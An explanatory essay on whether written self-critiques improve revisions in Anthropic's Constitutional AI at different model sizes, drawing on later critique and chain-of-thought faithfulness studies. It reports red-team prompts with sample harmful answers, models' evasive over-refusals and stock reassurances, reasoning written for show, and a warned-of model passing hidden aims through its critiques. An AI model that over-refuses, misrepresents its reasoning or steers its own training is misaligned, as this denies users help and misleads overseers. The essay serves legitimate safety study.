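# Critiques and direct revision in Constitutional AI: what a written critique adds at different model sizes

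## How a model revises its own answers, with and without a critique

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had language models criticise their own harmful answers before rewriting them. They found that the criticism raised the harmlessness scores of small models' rewrites but made almost no difference for the largest model, with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

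The researchers worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A language model first learns to continue text, which is called pretraining, and then learns to behave as an assistant. A common method for the second stage in 2022 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses and further training moves the model towards the kind they prefer. Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, paid crowdworkers asked a model for help with a task and picked the more helpful of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to bait the model into bad behaviour, which is called red teaming, and picked the more *harmful* response.

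### Why Anthropic wanted to do without harm labels

Red-teamers picked the worse response, which let them push a model as far as possible toward harmful behavior but produced poor training data. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that beyond the first turn of a conversation, their models never learned what a sophisticated answer to a harmful request might look like, because the data showed only what to avoid. A reply such as "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score. At one stage of the project, many of the trained models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

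Constitutional AI was partly an attempt to get rid of this evasiveness. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that turns down harmful requests and explains its objections. They also disliked the opacity of human labels, because nobody can read tens of thousands of comparisons and summarize what they collectively train a model to do. A short list of rules is easy to read. Labels are also slow to replace, since changing the objective means collecting new ones. The team wanted to study how AI systems could help supervise other AI systems, in case models become more capable than the people who check them. In its April 2023 policy memo, *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic added that the method spares crowdworkers exposure to offensive outputs.

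Constitutional AI used no human labels for harm, but people still labelled helpfulness and wrote both the rules and the worked examples that showed the model how to apply them.

Constitutional AI has two stages. In the first, supervised stage, a model critiques and rewrites its own harmful answers, and the researchers fine-tune a model on the rewrites (that is, train it further on them). This stage is meant to bring the model's usual answers close to the wanted behaviour early, so that the second stage, reinforcement learning, needs less exploration. In the second stage, a model judges which of two responses better fits a written rule. These judgements, mixed with human labels for helpfulness, are used to train the scoring model that supplies the reward.

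### The neighbour's wifi

The loop starts from a helpful-only model, which has been trained with human feedback about helpfulness but not harmlessness. Such a model follows instructions well, including harmful ones. The loop relies on this because the model has to produce a harmful response and then follow an instruction to fix it.

In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. This is a red-team prompt, written to draw out a harmful answer. The model first agrees and gives fabricated advice to use an app named VeryEasyHack. The researchers' program then adds a critique request to the conversation, a fixed instruction to identify how the model's last response was harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. The model writes in its critique that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and is possibly illegal. It then receives a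 revision request, an instruction to rewrite the response without any content of those kinds. In the revision, the model calls the hack an invasion of privacy, advises strongly against it and warns of legal trouble.

The same model writes both the critique and the revision. Its parameters stay fixed throughout, and only its input text changes.

The program then joins the original prompt to the revision and discards the initial response, the two requests and the critique. The result has the same form as any other prompt and answer, so the program can repeat the process with a new pair of requests. The training data therefore contains no critiques, so a critique can help the fine-tuned model only through the wording of the revision.

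Direct revision omits the critique step. In the wifi example, the revision request comes immediately after the model recommends VeryEasyHack, so the model has to find and fix the fault in a single piece of writing. It still has a standard to work from, since the revision request in this example lists the same seven faults as the critique request. It lacks only a text that applies the list to this particular answer and identifies privacy and the law as the problems. A capable model may not need that text, because privacy and illegality are the obvious objections to hacking a neighbour's wifi, and the model could well raise both on its own. The match between critique and revision in the example is therefore weak evidence that the critique produced the revision.

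### The two paths in notation

A little notation makes the comparison exact. Let

- x be the prompt, including any earlier turns of the conversation;
- y₀ be the initial response;
- q be the critique request, and c the critique that the model writes in reply;
- r be the revision request;
- y₁ be the revision;
- p(a | b) be the probability that the model produces text a when its context is b.

The sign "~" means "is a random draw from". Direct revision takes one draw:

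y₁ ~ p(y₁ | x, y₀, r)

Critiqued revision takes two:

c ~ p(c | x, y₀, q)

y₁ ~ p(y₁ | x, y₀, q, c, r)

Every p comes from the same model, so the critique can matter only if its presence or content changes the distribution from which the model draws y₁.

A critique can affect a revision through its presence or through its content. If the model writes the same revision whatever the critique says, but a better one than it would write with no critique, the improvement comes from the presence of extra text about harm. Some of that improvement may be due to the request q, which enters the context together with c. If a critique about privacy leads to a revision that addresses privacy, and a critique about racism to one that addresses racism, the content matters. If p(y₁ | x, y₀, q, c, r) equals p(y₁ | x, y₀, r) for every critique the model is likely to write, the critique has no effect on the revision,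 however perceptive it may be.

Since c is itself a random draw, the critiqued path as a whole yields an average over all the critiques the model might have written:

p(y₁ | critiqued path) = Σ p(c | x, y₀, q) · p(y₁ | x, y₀, q, c, r), summed over c

An experiment that tests critiqued revisions against direct ones compares this average with p(y₁ | x, y₀, r). A small gap can mean that critiques do nothing, or that good critiques help on some draws about as much as bad ones hurt on others.

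The formulas apply whether or not c is true. A mistaken critique may still push the model towards a harmless answer, and an accurate one may leave the distribution unchanged. The critique also need not describe the process that led the model to write y₀ or y₁. Comparing harmlessness scores can therefore show only whether critiques improve revisions, not whether they are accurate or explain what the model did.

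### Sixteen principles and five worked examples

Each principle pairs a critique request with a revision request, and the list of principles is the "constitution" in the method's name. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles for the supervised stage and drew one at random for each revision step. They admit they chose the principles in an ad hoc way. Many are near-duplicates about harm in general. Others are narrower, covering misogyny, help with crimes, or content unfit for young children, and one has the model compare its response with what a sensitive friend or therapist would say.

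How much is lost by revising directly depends on the wording of each pair of requests. In most pairs, the revision request repeats the standard in the critique request, as in the wifi example, so skipping the critique loses little. In one pair, however, only the critique request mentions the possibility that the user is deliberately baiting the assistant. The revision request just calls for a version that avoids saying anything harmful, so without the critique step the model is never prompted to consider baiting. Four of the 16 critique requests call for the strongest argument that the response was at fault or could be better, so the resulting critiques are probably not always measured.

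Varying the number of principles hardly changed harmlessness scores. The researchers expected a longer list to produce more varied revisions, which would help exploration in the reinforcement-learning stage, but they did not measure this variety.

These 16 principles were chosen for research, and Anthropic used a different set for Claude. In January 2026, it replaced Claude's list of standalone principles with a new constitution, explaining that models need to understand the reasons behind the behaviour asked of them. Claude now uses the constitution to construct several kinds of training data, including responses in line with its values and rankings of possible responses.

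The 2022 models sometimes wrote a critique where a revision belonged, or the reverse. Bai and colleagues dealt with this by few-shot prompting, which means placing worked examples in the context ahead of the real case. (The notation above leaves these examples out.) Four of the five examples concern harm, and the fifth concerns truthfulness, with an assistant that has overstated what it knows about the orbit of Mercury. In two of the harm examples the assistant has already answered well, once by talking a user out of setting fire to his boss's car and once by objecting to a tirade against poor people. In both, the critique approves of the answer and the revision repeats it word for word, which gives the model a precedent for finding no fault and changing nothing. The critique in the first example describes arson as dangerous, illegal and something that "should be condoned", presumably a slip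 for "condemned".

### The training data

Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the red-team prompts, and a pretrained model generated another 140,335 after seeing a few examples, for a total of 182,831. For each prompt, the researchers sampled four critique-revision pairs in sequence from a helpful-only model, giving 731,324 revisions. They sampled at temperature 1, which uses the model's own probabilities without adjusting them to favour the most likely words.

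Training on these revisions alone could have made the model less useful. To guard against that, the team used a helpful-only model to sample two ordinary responses to each of 135,296 human-written helpfulness prompts. This added 270,592 examples, a little over one for every three revisions.

They then fine-tuned a pretrained model, rather than the helpful-only model that had written the critiques and revisions, for one pass through the mixture. The paper is inconsistent about which revisions the mixture included. The introduction mentions only the final ones, while the method section includes revisions from all the steps. The method section is more likely to be correct, because the team also trained a series of models on revisions up to and including the first, second, third or fourth. The resulting model, called SL-CAI (supervised-learning Constitutional AI), is the starting point for the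 reinforcement-learning stage.

All of this used critiqued revisions. The paper includes direct revision as a side experiment. The researchers compared the two kinds of revision by score but did not train a model on the direct ones.

### What a harmlessness score means

The scores come from a preference model, a language model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. It is trained on comparisons to give the preferred response a higher number than the rejected one. To compare critiqued with direct revisions, Bai and colleagues scored both with one 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on harmlessness comparisons. The preference models in their revision experiments were trained only on human feedback, so the evaluation relied on human harm labels, which the team had kept out of the training method.

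A score means nothing in isolation. Add 10 to every score and each prediction stays the same, because the predictions depend only on differences. Write d for the score of response A minus the score of response B. The probability that a person prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where e is about 2.718. This is the convention in the earlier assistant paper, where Bai and colleagues write the exponent as B's score minus A's, which is the same quantity as −d. With d = 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 gives 73%. Equal scores give 50%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 0.1 gives 52.5%, hardly better than a coin toss. Readers who know chess ratings can take one point of score as about 174 Elo points.

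The formula applies to a pair of responses, so applying it to an average score difference can give the wrong preference rate. If critiqued revisions score 2 points higher on half the prompts and the same on the other half, the average difference is 1. The formula gives 73% for that difference, but people would prefer the critiqued revision about 69% of the time.

Bai and colleagues checked the formula's probabilities against held-out comparisons. A preference model trained only on helpfulness matched them very closely. One trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly under-confident, so its higher-scoring response won somewhat more often than the formula predicts. Calibration got worse at high scores, where there was little data. Revisions score higher than initial responses, so the poorer calibration affects the texts that the critique experiment compares.

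The score predicts which response a crowdworker would choose. In a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Crowdworkers at the time also tended to favour evasive replies, and Bai and colleagues think this likely led preference models trained on both kinds of comparison to reward evasiveness. If the harmlessness model also rewards evasiveness, a revision reduced to a curt refusal could outscore one that explains the harm, even though Anthropic wanted the explanation.

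## What Anthropic measured, and what it left unmeasured

Bai and colleagues tested the critique step by leaving it out (an ablation). Models of several sizes revised their answers with and without a critique, and one harmlessness preference model scored all the revisions. They reported the results in one chart and two short paragraphs under the heading "Are Critiques Necessary?".

Anthropic doesn't give the scores from its chart comparing critiqued and direct revisions in the text or in a table, nor does it list the model sizes or the number of prompts. The models probably resemble those in its earlier assistant paper, for which Bai and colleagues trained seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the one before.

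### Three descriptions of one chart

Bai and colleagues describe the result in three places, and the descriptions don't quite match.

| Place in the paper | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| List of contributions | Critiques improve harmlessness | The same claim, with no exception for size |
| Main text | Critiqued revisions score better | No noticeable difference |
| Caption of the chart | Critiqued revisions generally score higher | Similar scores, though critiques are "always slightly better" |

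The claim in the list of contributions is too broad, since anyone who read only that list would expect critiques to help at every model size. The main text and the caption are compatible if "noticeable" means large enough to matter. Read that way, they say that critiqued revisions are clearly better for small models and slightly better for large ones. That is the best reading of the evidence, although the phrase "always slightly better" is weaker evidence than it seems.

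A slight lead may be due to chance. Bai and colleagues mention no error bars or significance test for this chart, though they do discuss error bars for their charts of crowdworker ratings. The size of the gap that chance could produce depends on the number of prompts, which they don't report. Suppose the difference in score between a critiqued and a direct revision varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 2 points. Over n independent prompts, the average difference then has a standard error of 2/√n, which is 0.2 for 100 prompts and 0.02 for 10,000. A true gap of 0.1 would be indistinguishable from noise with 100 prompts but clear with 10,000.

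The word "always" is informative because, if critiques had no effect, direct revision would sometimes score higher by chance. Critiqued revisions would score higher for both of two large models a quarter of the time, and for all seven models only once in 128. But this arithmetic assumes that the errors are independent, and one preference model scored everything. If it overrates some stock phrase that critiques tend to introduce, every comparison will be biased towards critiques.

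It is also unclear why model size matters. A larger model presumably writes a different initial response, a better critique and a better revision, all at the same time. Small models may gain from critiques because they can't find and fix a fault in one step, or because their direct revisions are so poor that almost any extra prompting helps. Either way, a team that had tested only small models would have concluded that the critique step matters a good deal. Bai and colleagues had warned in the earlier paper that studying alignment only in small models could mislead people about larger ones.

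Bai and colleagues found that large models' revisions had similar harmlessness scores with and without critiques. They never write that direct revision is enough for large models. That conclusion would require assuming that the score captures everything that matters in a revision, and that revisions with equal scores would train equally good models.

### How far to trust the scores

The preference model is on weak ground at both ends of the size range.

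The largest benefit from critiques appears in small models, where the preference model scoring the responses had the least relevant training. Almost all the preference data in the earlier assistant paper came from 52-billion-parameter models, and Bai and colleagues point out that responses from much smaller models tend to fall outside what their preference models saw in training. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar setup at Anthropic, in which the comparisons used to train the harmlessness preference model came from attacks on a 52-billion-parameter model.

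The benefit is probably still real. In the earlier paper, crowdworkers judged that training on such scores improved even models more than fifty times smaller than the largest. The preference models also gave clearly lower scores to harmful replies in an outside collection of chatbot conversations, which likely differed considerably from their training data. The scores therefore seem reliable enough on unfamiliar text to show which kind of revision is better, but converting the small models' gap into an exact preference rate would be unwise.

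The problem for large models is that their responses score high. Bai and colleagues found that the preference model was worse at picking the response people preferred when both responses scored above a threshold, and its accuracy fell further as they raised the threshold. One of their later preference models agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between responses from the project's earliest models, but only 67% of comparisons between responses from its most refined ones. Good responses are harder to tell apart, and the training data had too few of them. This shortage was probably worse for harmlessness, because red-teamers steered each conversation toward more harmful responses.

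A real difference between two good revisions could therefore produce only a very small difference in score. If so, critiques help the largest models more than the chart shows.

But the narrow gap could simply be real. Bai and colleagues read through samples and found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content. If a strong model can do that without a critique, there is little left for a critique to improve.

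Asking people to compare critiqued and direct revisions from the 52-billion-parameter model could have settled this. Bai and colleagues collected 10,274 human comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, but these compared trained models with each other. If people preferred the critiqued revision only 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.1 points, the test would have needed about 3,100 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the 5% significance level.

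A further complication is that the preference models were probably biased towards evasive answers. For the new crowdworker tests, Bai and colleagues changed the instructions to ask workers to prefer a thoughtful answer over an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The harmlessness gap between the helpful-only model and the model trained on both kinds of feedback was then much smaller than in the earlier paper. They had also switched to a different supplier of workers, which may explain some of the change, but they believe that penalising evasiveness was the reason.

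The preference data dates from before the change, so the scores understate what critiques add if critiques tend to produce explanations and direct revision tends to produce bare refusals. The scores could instead overstate it if harsh critiques lead the model to include less in its revisions. Bai and colleagues observed that revised responses were rarely evasive, but they did not compare how evasive the responses were with and without critiques.

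### Helpfulness and repeated revision

The comparison also leaves out helpfulness, which is odd, because Bai and colleagues had a way to measure it. Elsewhere in the paper, they score a model's successive revisions with three 52-billion-parameter preference models, one for harmlessness, one for helpfulness and one trained on a mixture of both. With each further revision, the harmlessness and mixed scores rose and the helpfulness score fell.

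Some of that fall is unavoidable. The prompts were red-team prompts, and the most "helpful" reply to someone who wants to steal from a shop is a good plan for stealing. The two standards conflict sharply. In the earlier paper, preference models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. But a revision can also remove useful content, such as a pointer to a food bank. A precise critique might help the model cut only the harmful part, while an overstated one might lead it to cut too much. The Constitutional AI paper reports no helpfulness scores for direct revisions, so readers can't tell from it which happens more often.

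The chart of repeated revisions doesn't show whether critiques help, because each round gave the model a new critique, another attempt at rewriting and a freshly drawn principle, and any of these could have raised the score. Separating their effects would require a matching sequence of direct revisions. Bai and colleagues also repeat the usual warning about high scores, and when they read the later revisions themselves, they found it less obvious that these were improvements.

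In Anthropic's printed example, much of the change between revisions comes from the principle drawn in each round. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the initial response recommends busy hours and small items. The first revision already condemns theft and suggests assistance programmes and food banks. The third adds a plea not to commit a crime. The fourth, written after a critique about what is suitable for young children, no longer mentions that stealing is illegal.

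Repeated revision also matters for the ablation because each critique adds text. In the grocery example, the first critique is 67 words and the first revision is 37, so writing both took almost three times as many words as writing the revision alone. Across the full training set, direct revision would have avoided one critique per revision.

A fairer comparison would give both methods the same amount of computation. With roughly the computation needed for one critique and one revision, a model could often write two direct revisions, each under a different principle. The second might close some of the gap for small models if it raised the score as further critiqued revisions did. Another option would be to sample several direct revisions and keep the one that the preference model scores highest, but that would reintroduce human harm labels, which the method was designed to avoid. Bai and colleagues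 tried neither, so their result shows that adding critiques helps small models, but not that critiques are the best use of the extra computation.

### From better revisions to a better model

The revisions were made only to train SL-CAI. The scores don't show whether critiques lead to a better model after training. Bai and colleagues could have tested this by training a second SL-CAI model on direct revisions.

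It is hard to guess how such a model would have turned out. Crowdworkers judged the models trained with reinforcement learning to be significantly more harmless than SL-CAI, so a modest deficit in the revisions might have disappeared by the end of training, perhaps even for small models. But an average score doesn't measure variety. If a large model's direct revisions all fell back on the same polite refusal, they could match the critiqued revisions' average score and still leave the next model with a narrower range of responses.

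### Why Anthropic kept the critiques

Bai and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the critique step, both hedged with "may". First, critiques may make the model's reasoning more transparent, which would be useful even if the revisions were no better. This benefit is uncertain, especially since they found that the 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate. Second, this sort of reasoning may help models uncover subtler harms or unintended consequences.

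The ablation was a poor test of that second hope. Requests for help with theft or hacking are plainly harmful, and a capable model hardly needs a written critique to notice. The paper has some indirect support elsewhere. The researchers assembled 438 pairs of responses, 217 of them new and mostly designed as subtler tests of harmlessness, and asked models to pick the better response in each pair. Larger models were significantly more accurate when they first wrote out their reasoning step by step, known as a chain of thought. Written reasoning therefore helped large models judge responses, including in harder cases, but choosing between two finished answers is easier than finding and repairing a hidden fault in one's own.

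## What the critique contributes to the revision

The 52-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing from its critiques, many of which were inaccurate or overstated. Even so, Bai and colleagues found its revisions generally less harmful than the initial responses. A revision can apparently be an improvement even when the critique before it is wrong. The paper's example of a user asking how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught helps explain why.

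### Four critiques of a shoplifting guide

The first critique is mostly sound. It faults the response for giving practical help with a crime and encouraging theft. It is less convincing when it credits the response with warning against getting caught, and when it claims that stealing cheap items can harm lower-income communities. The first revision describes stealing as unethical and illegal, in line with the critique, but leaves out the point about communities. It also suggests assistance programmes and food banks, which the critique doesn't mention.

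In the second critique, the model calls the response perfect. The program requests a revision anyway, and the model makes two small edits. It changes "against the law" to "illegal" and adds that food banks can help with the cost of groceries. The critique had praised the response for identifying theft as "unethical and illegal", and the revision now contains those words. The wording of a critique can apparently carry over into a revision even when the critique asks for no change.

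The third critique is partly wrong. It calls for the response to point out that theft is illegal, which the response already did. It also calls for stronger discouragement and a mention of the harm to society. The third revision opens by stating that theft is illegal, adds that theft harms others, and ends with a plea to the user not to commit a crime.

In the fourth critique, the model writes that frank talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although nothing in the conversation suggests that the user is a child. It recommends simply stating that stealing is wrong. The fourth revision does this and replaces the words "illegal" and "crime" with a sentence about treating others respectfully.

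The third and fourth critiques had small but clear effects on the revisions' content, even though one was partly mistaken and the other irrelevant. The large change, from a guide to theft to advice against it, came in the first revision. A capable model would probably have made that change from the revision request alone, but this is a guess because the paper doesn't include a direct revision of the same answer.

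### Three explanations of the size pattern

One possible reason critiques help small models but not large ones is that a small model can't both find a fault and repair it while writing the revision, so the critique identifies the fault for it. If so, a critique of the answer being revised should help more than a critique of some other answer, and a small model should benefit from critiques written by a stronger one. Large models should also benefit from critiques when the faults are too subtle to notice while rewriting.

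The critique may help regardless of what it says about the response. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each word, so extra text gives it more computation before the revision begins. The critique and the prompt requesting it also repeat the standard, which may be useful to a small model that loses track of instructions. If so, a generic or mismatched critique should work about as well as a real one.

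Large models may also already be at the top of the scale, leaving no room for critiques to raise the score. If so, nothing else should raise it either, but harmlessness scores kept rising with repeated revision, and Bai and colleagues report no exception for large models. That counts against a strict ceiling, although some of the rise may not be real. It is still possible that the faults in these answers are so obvious that a large model repairs most of them unaided. This amounts to the diagnosis explanation, in which large models don't need the diagnosis in writing.

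### Replacing the critique with other text

Researchers can test whether extra text alone helps a model by replacing meaningful text with filler. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this at Anthropic in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They replaced the model's written reasoning with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest reasoning sample for each question. Accuracy did not rise, and on some tasks it fell slightly, so extra computation alone did not help that model. The experiment doesn't test whether reminding a model of a standard helps, because the dots contain no such reminder.

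Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. They had Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, revise its own answers to WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks scored here out of 100. They varied only the feedback, giving the model a critique of the answer it was revising, a critique of a different answer, a fixed piece of general advice, or no critique.

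Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues made a similar comparison during training in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2026, first released in 2025). In their method, a student model answers a problem, and a stronger teacher model criticises the answer and writes a better one. The student then trains to produce the better answer from the problem, its own attempt and the critique. At test time it sees only the problem. For about 10,000 problems, the researchers kept the attempts and target answers the same and varied only the critiques. The table shows the students' accuracy on three mathematics tests after training.

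| Critique supplied | Gain in writing score (Kim) | MATH-500 (Kapusuzoglu) | AMC23 (Kapusuzoglu) | AIME24 (Kapusuzoglu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for this answer | +2.78 | 55.5% | 31.7% | 12.2% |
| Generic | +1.01 | 54.0% | 26.7% | 7.8% |
| Written for another answer | +0.55 | 53.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% |
| None | +0.97 | not tested here | not tested here | not tested here |

In every column, relevant critiques did best and mismatched ones did worst, below even generic advice. If any text about faults were enough, the mismatched critiques should have kept most of the benefit. However, some of the mathematics gaps are small. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so a gap of 4.4 percentage points is between one and two problems.

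Neither experiment applies directly to Constitutional AI. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues tested what a model learns from training on critiques, whereas SL-CAI's training included none. They also studied only mathematics and structured reasoning, where it is usually clear what went wrong. The writing experiment is closer because it measured the revisions themselves, but its best critiques came from a critic trained specifically to help its reviser. A 120-billion-parameter critic without that training produced a gain of only 1.49, about half a point more than revising without a critique. Anthropic's model had no such training either.

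Mismatching critiques would also be a weaker test on red-team prompts. A critique of one short story is nearly useless for another, but the complaint that a response encourages crime applies to many harmful answers. Generic critiques might therefore do much better in Anthropic's setting, but its results don't show whether they would.

### Better critics and better revisers

In its comparison, Anthropic increased the size of the critic and the reviser together. Kim and colleagues varied them separately on 1,000 WritingBench tasks. They first replaced a smaller critic with a larger one while keeping the initial response and the reviser fixed. Then they replaced a smaller reviser with a larger one while keeping the initial response and the critique fixed.

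A language model rated the quality of each critique without seeing the revision, and separately rated adherence, meaning how fully the revision followed the critique. The benchmark's evaluator scored how much the response improved. The table shows the difference the larger model made, with all scores on a 10-point scale.

| Change | Held fixed | Critique quality | Adherence | Improvement in response |
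|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, 8B to 32B | Qwen3-4B reviser | +0.165 | −0.169 | +0.060 |
| Critic, 8B to 32B | Qwen3-8B reviser | +0.132 | −0.223 | +0.094 |
| Critic, 8B to 32B | Qwen3-32B reviser | +0.102 | +0.014 | +0.017 |
| Critic, 8B to 70B | Llama-3.2-3B reviser | +0.320 | +0.039 | +0.134 |
| Critic, 8B to 70B | Llama-3.1-8B reviser | +0.331 | +0.005 | +0.146 |
| Reviser, 4B to 32B | Qwen3-32B critique | same critique | +1.296 | +0.375 |
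| Reviser, 8B to 32B | Qwen3-32B critique | same critique | +1.001 | +0.314 |
| Reviser, 3B to 70B | Llama-3.3-70B critique | same critique | +1.759 | +0.561 |
| Reviser, 8B to 70B | Llama-3.3-70B critique | same critique | +1.094 | +0.322 |

Larger critics always wrote higher-rated critiques, but these improved the responses by only 0.09 points more on average. Given identical critiques, larger revisers added 0.39 points on average.

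This fits poorly with the diagnosis explanation. If small revisers mainly lack a diagnosis, a better one should help them a lot, but the 4-billion-parameter reviser gained only 0.06 points from the larger critic. Larger revisers also made more of the changes that the same critique called for. This suggests that critiques should matter more as models grow, but Anthropic found the opposite.

There are two reasons not to reject the diagnosis explanation yet. First, the smallest critic in these comparisons had 8 billion parameters, and its critiques may have contained most of what a small reviser could use. Second, the reviser comparisons did not include revisions made without a critique. A 70-billion-parameter model would surely improve a much smaller model's draft without one, so part of its advantage comes from writing better. The adherence scores are better evidence that larger revisers make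 more use of critiques.

One of the paper's examples suggests how the two results might be consistent. For a martial-arts story, the 32-billion-parameter critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending. The 8-billion-parameter reviser adopted a few isolated parts of this plan, and adherence was 3.50. The smaller critic asked for local changes, such as adding a rival. The same reviser made most of them, and adherence was 8.75. Kim and colleagues picked such cases deliberately and warn against concluding that small critics are better in general.

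Repairing a story is difficult even when the reviser knows what is wrong with it, whereas a guide to shoplifting is easy to replace with two sentences against theft. A small model may therefore be limited by its ability to fix problems in fiction and by its ability to identify them in harmful answers. That would reconcile the two findings, but testing it would require an experiment like this one on red-team prompts.

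Parameter count is only a rough guide to how well a model revises. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, gave 19 models feedback that was always correct and complete, because a program checked simple requirements such as word counts and listed every violation. After up to eight revisions, the models' average success rates ranged from 17.4% to 99.8%. Within the main Qwen3 series, success rose steadily with size, from 17.4% at 1.7 billion parameters to 56.0% at 32 billion. But Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters reached 75.8%, beating both the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. So even perfect feedback doesn't guarantee a successful revision, and how a model was trained can matter more than its size.

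### Why written reasoning helped large models judge

Written reasoning had the opposite relation to model size when models in the Constitutional AI paper judged which of two responses was better. On that task, a chain of thought helped the larger models, and averaging over five chains of thought improved the results slightly more. Based on these trends, Bai and colleagues expected models larger than 52 billion parameters to become competitive with preference models trained on human labels.

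A model that judges without a chain of thought must choose option A or option B in its next word, whereas a direct revision runs to dozens of words, and the model can build on each one as it writes the next. Once it has written that stealing is unethical and illegal, it has in effect written a short critique, and the rest of the revision can follow from that. A separate critique therefore adds less to a revision than a chain of thought adds to a choice between two letters.

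Judging also leaves less room for error than revising. Only one of the two options counts as correct, and many of the pairs required the model to recognize subtle harms. A model revising a reply to someone who wants to shoplift can write many different acceptable answers. The difference between the two results may therefore come from the difficulty of the test questions as much as from the kind of task.

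The written text also constrains the output far more in judging than in revision. A critique about the need for stronger discouragement leaves nearly all of the revision's wording open. In judging, the chains of thought typically stated outright which option was better, so the model's probabilities for the options came out close to 0 or 1. The researchers had to limit these probabilities to between 40% and 60% when using them as training labels, because otherwise the trained models learned to give more extreme responses.

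### Whether a critique explains its revision

Critiques can make a model's reasoning more transparent, as Anthropic hoped, only if the revisions depend on them. If a model would have written the same revision regardless of the critique, the critique may still correctly describe what was wrong with the initial response, but it can't explain why the model revised the response that way.

Large models may have used their critiques even though the scores were similar. In the grocery example, the fourth critique removed every mention of the law, which may hardly have changed the harmlessness score. A proper test would alter the critique and check whether the revision changes to match. The mismatched critiques in the writing experiment come close to this test. They produced worse revisions than no critique did, so that 8-billion-parameter reviser was clearly using the critiques.

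Researchers have studied the same question more thoroughly for chains of thought, which they call faithful if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the final answer changed. Cutting it short changed the answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of easier questions. To compare model sizes, they used a simpler measure, how often a model's answer changed when it wrote no reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter one. This looks similar to the critique result, where removing the text also made less difference to the largest model.

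Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found similar trends in other model families but doubted that the measure captured faithfulness. A weak model that tends to pick option A will often give the same answer with or without reasoning. After they corrected for this habit, the measure closely tracked accuracy (R² = 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect fit). A model that is right with or without its reasoning looks unfaithful by this measure, though it may not need the reasoning for that question.

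*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) supports this reading. Xin had 25 models track four letters through a series of swaps between boxes, writing down the arrangement after each swap. Xin then replaced one written arrangement with a wrong one and checked whether the rest of the answer followed it. In the Qwen3 family, the answer followed the wrong arrangement 16–18% of the time for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and 97–100% of the time at 14 billion. Part of this rise reflects small models failing at the task altogether, but among models that could do the task, the trend remained when Xin counted only problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to that point. With four or more swaps, none of these models did better than chance without writing the steps down, so the large models relied on the text because they needed it.

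On questions that models can answer from memory, size has the opposite effect. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) studies DeepSeek-R1 models on general-knowledge questions, using probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) to predict the final answer partway through the reasoning. Near the start, the probes predicted larger models' answers more accurately than smaller models', which suggests that much of the later reasoning was for show.

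A model might follow its critique closely and still not disclose something else that shaped the revision. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young examined whether 12 reasoning models acknowledged hints that had influenced their answers, and found almost no relationship between model size and the rate of acknowledgment (R² = 0.07). Two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

Applied to critiques, these results suggest that a large model depends on a critique when it could not have found the fault without writing it down. This is more likely with subtle harms than with theft or hacking. Critiques of subtle harms may well be the most transparent too, but this is an extrapolation, because the chain-of-thought experiments used questions with definite answers.

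### When mistaken critiques feed into training

Inaccurate critiques could also do damage. The LessWrong post *model driven feedback could amplify alignment failures* warns that training a model on its own outputs may worsen its existing faults. In the worst case, a model with hidden aims could use its role as critic to pass them on. The author would rather keep people at the centre of the feedback process, even if that is slower. A commenter notes that Anthropic had apparently noticed something similar without worrying much, and quotes the passage in which Bai and colleagues report inaccurate critiques but generally less harmful revisions.

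That observation is reassuring about harm on average, but less so about mistakes that many critiques share, because a consistent mistake could pass into thousands of revisions and from there into SL-CAI. The grocery example contains a small mistake of this kind. Its fourth revision is vaguer about the law for the sake of a child, though no child is involved. A model that ignored its critiques would avoid this problem, but its critiques would then explain nothing. The accuracy of a critique therefore matters more when the revision depends on it more.

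The later reinforcement-learning stage shows that exaggeration can happen. Bai and colleagues found that models trained too long on AI feedback could become overly harsh, or reassure users with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". This is hard to blame on AI feedback in particular, since Anthropic's earlier models, trained on human labels, had recommended therapy too often.

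## Whether later experiments find the same pattern

Many researchers have run the critique-and-revise loop since 2022, but few have also tested direct revision, in which the model revises without a critique. Experiments without this comparison can show that the loop works, but not that the critique is the reason.

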